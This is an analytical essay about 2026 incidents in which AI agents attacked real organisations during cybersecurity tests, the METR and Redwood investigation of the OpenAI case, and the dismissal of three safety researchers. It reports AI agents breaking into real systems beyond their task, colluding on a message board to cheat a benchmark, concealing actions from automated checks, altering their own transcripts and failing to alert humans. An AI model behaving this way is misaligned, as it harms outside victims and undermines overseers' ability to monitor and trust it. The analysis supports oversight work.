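OpenAI's disclosure gave its competitors reason to check whether the same thing had happened to them. Anthropic began its review two days later, on 23 July. It searched 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day after seeing suspicious transcripts. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

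All three incidents happened in tests built with Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four, but it never stopped for that reason.

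In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the target was real.

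Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It is right that its models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not break out of their sandbox, and a false statement in the prompt is a strong excuse for the early part of each attack. But that statement does not excuse the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos 5 had fallen short, because it went to extraordinary lengths to publish its package. At one point Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself again to treat everything as a simulation.

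Anthropic said about as little as OpenAI about the human side of the failure. It wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and that either company could have found it by checking the network or reading the transcripts. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This was gracious towards Irregular, but Anthropic did not say which company was supposed to have checked.

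The first search also missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents for the first search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly.

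So METR's review had led to a finding before METR reported anything. A company that collects records for its own use can stop when it thinks it has enough, but if it has promised them to an outsider, it has to check whether the set is complete. Anthropic's speed still seems defensible, because if it had waited until August to be sure, three organisations would have gone another month without knowing about the attacks.

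Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and announced on 9 September that it had found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek reports that it found no further cases "of comparable or greater severity", which does not rule out milder incidents.

### Google, Meta and the Australian portal

Google and Meta also reported break-ins during tests run by Irregular. According to the New York Times article, the companies had not known about the attacks when they happened. Irregular was therefore involved in incidents at three competing developers, and its records could help show whether the same mistake caused them. Anthropic wrote in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Irregular knows the test environments well, but it would be examining its own work and reporting on customers it presumably wants to keep.

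OpenAI's wider review found more cases. On 28 July it reported that its models had used publicly exposed login details for four accounts at other services during the Hugging Face attack, and for a few more in other tests. It said it had so far found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Times, by the end of September there had been about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems breached or tried to breach outside organisations, or misbehaved in other ways. Some involved websites of American government agencies.

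In one of the most sensitive cases, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Its July statement may well have been an honest summary of what it knew, but the review it described had not yet found the Medicare intrusion.

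### Discovery, delay and completeness

The following table compares the cases for which the dates are known.

| Break-in | What led to its discovery | Who held the records | Time from break-in to warning the victim | Time from discovery to warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own detection system, then an alert about other activity at OpenAI | Both companies | About a week; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Same day |
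| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic and Irregular | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Three days; one victim could not yet be reached |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Collecting transcripts for METR | Anthropic | More than six months | At most about six weeks |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal, 18 June | Came to light during OpenAI's wider review | OpenAI; the government for its own portal | 12 weeks | Between ten days and six weeks |

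Only Hugging Face noticed its attacker in time to respond. It had a good detection system and faced thousands of noisy actions over a weekend, while Claude's attacks were smaller and used basic techniques. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the attacks on them, so relying on victims to report these attacks would be unwise.

The developer has most control over the last column, since a company cannot warn anyone about an attack it has not found. Anthropic's three days included a weekend. OpenAI took at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, to tell Australia, and may have needed some of that time to confirm what the agent had done. But victims can investigate too, and many organisations delete detailed logs after a fixed period, so warning them early is often more useful than waiting for a complete account.

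Outside pressure or records contributed to most of the discoveries. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI and found its fourth case because of METR. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Because the institute had run the test, it did not have to wait for the developer to notice the actions or decide to disclose them.

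Outsiders find it much harder to check whether a developer has found every incident. Victims can confirm only what happened on their own systems. METR was due to receive all the transcripts from Anthropic's reported incidents, but even a thorough check of those would not show whether Anthropic had missed others. No human could read more than a tiny fraction of the 481 million transcripts searched, and the first automated search overlooked one break-in.

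An outside reviewer could test a company's search for break-ins by hiding transcripts of known break-ins among ordinary ones and counting how many the search turns up. The reviewer would also need a list of every test run, preferably compiled from computing or billing records. Anthropic's first search did not include the transcripts from the January case, so even a perfect detector would have missed it.

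## The METR and Redwood investigation inside OpenAI

To judge whether a company has found everything, an outsider has to estimate how much the company's search missed. METR and Redwood Research made such an estimate at OpenAI in August 2026, while studying how and why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They found that the first transcripts OpenAI gave them covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack.

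### The agreement

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who joined them under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work in its offices that evening. According to METR, the original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, for a total of six days.

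METR could afford to work without a fee, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, according to its list of updates. It accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000, but these probably threaten its independence less than its need for access does, because METR can raise money from other donors but could get OpenAI's transcripts only from OpenAI.

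OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model had first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the storage service the agents misused, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the team had no mandate to check whether an agent had gained administrator access before 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the investigation covered one week.

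The agreement also listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries in a post the day before, and OpenAI asked to include the one about the benchmark.

| Agreed question | The team's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells |
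| What instructions did the agents have? | To exploit one specified weakness in a target program |
| What were the key actions? | Agents set up a message board on 8 July, and the attack grew out of their joint work on cheating |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and many wanted to help other agents |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
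| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

### What the agreement excluded

The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. The dates covered also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own network, which continued after 13 July. The scope also left out whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

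METR's July post had suggested three other topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents on the board. This was a promising lead on the cause of the attack, but the team could not pursue it because the agreement did not cover training.

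None of the seven questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the restart on 7 July both fell within the agreed dates, but the team had no mandate to ask who had made those decisions or why. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the data. The investigation therefore can't establish whether managers ignored warnings, and the lack of criticism of managers in METR's report isn't evidence in their favour.

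### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

The team worked from two collections of records. One was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the agents' main message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries, but the agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. METR counted roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The other was a set of transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it depended on OpenAI to select the transcripts.

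The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and received about 200 others during their first visit. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the software flaws the agents had exploited. This is a sensible way for a security team to reconstruct a break-in, but it can find only the kinds of activity people already know to look for. It could easily miss an agent that helped plan the attack, or worked on another form of cheating, without leaving any of those signs.

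For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the text that identified the main message board, and 1,196 transcripts contained it. This set and the original one overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original transcripts were not in the new set. The new rule selected agents that had contact with the board, regardless of what they did there. It was also close to a method the team had proposed, so the team could judge for itself what the rule might miss.

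The larger set of transcripts changed the team's understanding of the attack. The team had earlier thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, referred to a stage in one of their projects, but it was part of an agent's name. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. With nearly all the participants' transcripts, the team could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them and work out the order of events. The team also discovered only then that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

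If OpenAI had held the team to the planned two days, the public report would have been much weaker. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the evidence was.

### The completeness check

To check whether the set of transcripts was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one.

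On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the true share was roughly 30%. Most of the messages about the attack had therefore come from agents whose transcripts the team had not seen.

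For the final set, the team drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent found the action that wrote each of 93 messages, linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. The itemised list in METR's report adds up to 101, apparently because of a counting error, but it also includes only one untraced message.

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Share traced | 95% confidence interval |
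|---|---|---|---|
| First set, about 285 | 15 about the attack, traced by METR | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| First set | The same 15, traced by OpenAI | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| First set | About 300 about the attack, traced by OpenAI | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, about 1,300 | 100 on any subject, traced to an agent | 99% | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
| Final set | The same 100, traced to an exact action | 93% | 86% to 97% |

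The intervals follow from the counts. They allow for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes in the tracing.

One of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent outside the final set, so the best estimate is that such agents wrote about 1% of the 63,000 messages, or some 600. The true share could be higher. If these agents had written 5.5% of the messages, nearly 3,500, a random sample of 100 would still include at most one of them about once in forty tries. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is consistent with the best estimate but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

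The seven messages without an identified action suggest that about 7% of the activity is missing, with a plausible range from 3% to 14%, which is consistent with METR's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity. Most of the gaps arose because a transcript stopped before the agent did or lost a portion when the agent's virtual computer was reset. METR used a separate method to estimate that resets alone had erased the records of 3% to 4% of the activity. Losing part of an agent's transcript is less serious than having no record of the agent at all, because the rest of the transcript usually shows what the agent was working on.

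A larger sample could still miss agents that coordinated away from the main board, because the team drew its messages from that board and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by contact with it. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but METR did not examine that figure carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. About a hundred transcripts reduce the risk somewhat, because they came only from the search for signs of intrusion, which did not require contact with the board.

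The AI agent could also have made mistakes in the tracing. Its instructions were to search exhaustively and to try creative methods if it failed at first. Any mistaken match would make the set look more complete than it was.

### What the team added to OpenAI's account

METR described some of the instructions OpenAI had left out of its technical report. According to the prompt, each agent was to use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach. Attacking Hugging Face was therefore well outside the task, and agents recognised this in their written reasoning. One decided to continue anyway, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it".

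Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The team searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating and found between three and six. None of them alerted a human, though some raised their concerns on the message board. A developer would be unwise to rely on one agent in a group to report the others.

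METR estimated that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had found that 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the share of unsolved tasks should be at least as high as the share of impossible ones. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed some impossible tasks by unintended means.

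### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Even at an average of one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person roughly 30 years to read full-time. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and checked selected passages by hand. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

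The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in August Greenblatt complained that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The AI readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

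GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

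Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was particularly awkward because the model had taken part in the attack. The team did not catch it lying in its analysis, but was not confident that they would have noticed a lie. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful, though OpenAI might have objected to sending a competitor transcripts from an unreleased model.

Some findings are more vulnerable to these errors than others. Identifying agents that used the message board takes little judgment, because a text search can find them. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack depended on the model's classification of what they had done. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable, because a credulous reader would tend to reach that conclusion even if it were false. OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression, which supports the finding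 a little. METR warned that its searches could have missed stronger examples.

### Altered transcripts and a deactivated model

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set, contained records that agents had altered. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed some alterations, including one by the agent that founded the message board. All the alterations the team found were small and obvious tests.

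METR could not rule out alterations that left no trace, but thought them unlikely. It reasoned that agents would have had to progress far beyond the small tests it saw, and that it would have expected to find some intermediate attempts. The argument is reasonable but assumes that the AI readers would have recognised one.

The altered transcripts seem to contradict OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. The two accounts may refer to different records, but METR could not reconcile them because it had not seen OpenAI's report.

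The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages first. METR thought this unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the team had not seen any succeed. But METR had no transcripts from that stage of the attack.

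The team could not question or rerun the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. With access to the model, investigators could have repeated the test without the impossible tasks to see whether the agents still looked for a way out. Instead, any conclusion about how the benchmark contributed relies on what the agents wrote and did in July. Deactivation was a sensible precaution for a model that had just broken into another company. Because the model was encrypted rather than deleted, OpenAI may still be able to run such an experiment under tight controls.

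### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, which was almost everything the team had learned. It removed less than the terms allowed. The team's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the team publish 30 of them word for word, and the team paraphrased some of the others.

OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Other redactions prevent readers from checking METR's calculations. For example, the team first estimated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity, then decided that this was too high, but OpenAI removed the team's reasons for lowering the estimate.

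METR put a statement at the top of the report saying that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the team's conclusions except where the report notes it. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, the authors could have indicated this in the statement, which makes a damaging redaction harder to hide. However, the assurance covers only what mattered to the team's conclusions, and the agreement had already limited those to seven questions.

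The redaction statement also does not cover changes of wording. OpenAI commented on the drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August, and in response the team made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The authors admitted that concern about future invitations influenced their judgment calls during this drafting and editing.

This kind of influence is more likely to soften a criticism than to produce a false number, so the report's counts deserve more trust than its tone. The authors deserve credit for admitting the influence, but they do not identify the passages they softened. Publishing OpenAI's comments beside the final text, at least where they contained no secrets, would have let readers judge the effect.

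The terms were still better than some that METR had accepted before. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test whether someone could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous by retraining it. METR did that work under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its published account to OpenAI for approval.

### Whether the investigation was independent

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and concluded that METR's account, though extensive, might be incomplete. This objection applies even if the investigators were honest, because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the evidence and could redact the result. It could also decide whether to invite the same people back. An outside financial auditor would not normally accept such control by a client.

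Mother Jones made a similar argument in November about OpenAI's later assessments, writing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the investigators examined. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the argument is based on published terms that readers can check.

The authors took a more favourable view. In a summary of the report, METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. The authors valued having access while OpenAI's own inquiry was still running, and they found its staff forthcoming. They had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI had twice invited them back when the evidence was inadequate.

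On 3 August the team asked for a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that assembling the data would take substantial additional time. In its next draft the team warned that it could be missing important events because its transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test, confirmed the problem and invited the team back. The team renewed its request on 13 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day.

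The authors are right that their access widened when they asked, though they had to ask more than once. They had some leverage because they could measure how much evidence was missing and intended to publish the result. OpenAI may also have wanted an accurate account, as its willingness to run the larger test suggests. But they only gained more data. The agreed dates and the seven questions stayed the same, so their leverage did not help them investigate the decisions of OpenAI's staff or the model's training.

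The team was independent in how it interpreted the evidence, though much less so in how it obtained its mandate. Its account of the agents' motive differed from the one in OpenAI's technical report, and it published evidence that transcripts had been altered and that its own tools were unreliable.

Whether this was a good precedent depends partly on what happened next. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of updates. OpenAI had therefore let outsiders examine one of its safeguards, a subject it had excluded in August, but they did not investigate why its safeguards had failed in July. METR also began to investigate Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

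In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes terms under which Apollo would have six people working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding was unfavourable, and Apollo could explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. The assessors would have clearer protection than the team had in August, and much more time.

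However, thezvi and Mother Jones judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI would also choose which employees Apollo could speak to. Apollo could publish what those employees said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Under those terms, an assessor would still find it hard to report that a manager had ignored a warning.

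## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers after the investigation

METR depended on OpenAI's staff as well as its transcripts. Around the start of October 2026, about five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, the investigators' main technical contact at the company, along with two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni says he had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI dismissed the three after a second internal investigation, into a suspected leak, and has disclosed very little about what it found.

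### The suspected leak

The three researchers worried that new model designs would make AI systems harder to monitor. Much of what OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack came from reasoning its agents had written down. But a model can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes each word. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, does this by passing information from later layers of its network back to earlier ones, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

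A Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who joined METR's team, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

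On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

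The three researchers each report hearing a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

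On 8 October the three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal. They also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with the outside evaluators (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

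OpenAI's explanation of Wang's case is particularly hard to follow. In its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself. The company may have objected to something she did with the email, but it has not said what.

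### The missing evidence

OpenAI has not published the policies, the investigators' findings or a description of the information involved. It has some good reasons not to. Former employees have a right to some privacy, and a company can't publicly prove that somebody leaked a trade secret without disclosing the secret again. But neither reason explains why OpenAI, according to the researchers, gave them no written account of what they had mishandled, since it could have done so privately.

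The researchers have not published Balesni's authorisation, the document he sent to Greenblatt or their messages, and may no longer have them. If a manager gave Balesni permission on Slack, OpenAI has the record, and he lost access to it when the company dismissed him. The disappearing messages may be gone for both sides.

Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary conversations, but he was the main contact in an inquiry into a break-in that was likely to lead to lawsuits. OpenAI probably had a duty to preserve his messages about it, so it had a legitimate reason to object. The company has said only that Signal was not approved and that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Deleting messages is a different offence from leaking secrets, and, as with Google's chats, the deletion does not show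 what the messages contained.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to request some of the missing evidence. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply.

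### Telling a breach from retaliation

A dated message from a manager allowing Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt would make it hard to justify dismissing him for that conversation, but it would not excuse him if he had left secrets in the document. Korbak's position is less clear, because a technical contact is supposed to talk to the investigators but isn't free to tell them everything he knows. Somebody would have to compare his messages with the subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded and with any instructions he had received.

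The content of the messages matters more than their number. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives model designs special protection. It withholds them from METR, although it has given METR's staff access similar to an employee's, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If one of the three had given an outsider the details of Astra's design, most AI developers would probably have treated it as a serious breach.

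But the researchers thought the secret design was dangerous, and they could hardly explain why without coming close to revealing it. A fair investigator would ask whether they had disclosed technical details that a competitor could use, or only the concern that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI had itself published that concern in its safety documentation for Astra, which, as Understanding AI notes, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's written reasoning.

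OpenAI's treatment of other employees would also be good evidence. The researchers' claim of a pretext would be stronger if any of the others OpenAI questioned during the leak investigation had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs. It would also be stronger if other employees had opened an executive's email by mistake and received only a warning. OpenAI wrote in October that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

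In April 2024, also after an internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent outside researchers a document about safety after removing what he thought was sensitive. He believed he was really dismissed for a memo warning the board about poor security. His account resembles Balesni's, which may mean that OpenAI consistently enforces a strict rule, or that it has twice used the rule against critics. Either way, OpenAI's staff had reason to know by 2026 that removing obvious secrets from a document might not protect them from dismissal.

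The timing fits both explanations. The dismissals came soon after METR's embarrassing report and Altman's promise to admit more outside evaluators, and Balesni says that in his last week he questioned why colleagues were still negotiating over small improvements in the evaluators' access (thezvi). They also came a few weeks after The Information's article, about as long as a leak investigation might take. The investigators' reasons for picking these three would be more useful evidence. OpenAI's account would be stronger if a log showed that one of them had opened a confidential file shortly before the article appeared. If the investigators had instead worked from a list of employees who often criticised the company, that would support the researchers.

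OpenAI has not named the people who made the decision. During the summer, Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times. Nothing published so far shows that this disagreement influenced his dismissal. Still, a company that dismisses someone who helped outsiders examine it should expect suspicion. OpenAI could have reduced that suspicion by giving the decision to independent directors advised by a law firm that had no part in the Hugging Face inquiry.

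The evidence now public isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. The researchers' claims are more specific, and OpenAI could refute several of them from its own records if they were false. But the researchers have a strong interest in how people see their dismissal, and OpenAI may know of violations they haven't mentioned.

### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects some employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models and requires those companies to report serious safety incidents to the state. Other state and federal laws protect a wider range of employees, but each covers only disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients.

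| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or a similar employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
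| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in most jobs | A suspected violation of a law or regulation | Government agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Mainly employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders and some related offences | Federal agencies, Congress or their managers |
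| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | People who report to the SEC | Suspected violations of securities law | The SEC |

METR is a private organisation and is not on any of these lists. A lawyer might argue that it was acting for OpenAI, but METR presented its work as independent and had no authority to correct anything at the company. An employee who told METR about a danger would therefore probably have no protection under SB 53 for that conversation, even if her employer had asked her to help. She would be safer telling the attorney general the same thing. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to people who tell an evaluator.

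The three researchers would have a better claim based on what they told OpenAI's own managers. Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, so at least some of them may qualify under SB 53. But they would have to show reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. A general argument that the industry should avoid certain designs might not be specific enough.

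If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would then have to produce the kind of evidence it has so far withheld, though perhaps only to a judge or a private arbitrator. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on their response. An anonymous channel would not have helped Korbak much, because his role required METR to know who he was.

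### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI's employees already had reason to be careful about speaking to outsiders. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises.

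That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. If the complaint was accurate, this restriction was more serious than the one that led to KBR's penalty in 2015. Senator Charles Grassley then asked OpenAI to show that it was not silencing its staff (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)).

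Because the exit agreements were written down, journalists could publish them and OpenAI had to defend or withdraw them. An unwritten limit on what employees may tell an evaluator is harder to challenge, and employees may not learn of it until they have crossed it.

### What a written permission would have to say

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right, because OpenAI has not explained what conduct it punished. Later investigators may never learn who stayed silent. The open letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

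OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is clearer about who may talk, but it would still discourage some witnesses. If an employee who isn't pre-approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee would have to let the company know she was talking, even if her complaint was about her manager. Anthropic instead encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who assess AI risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

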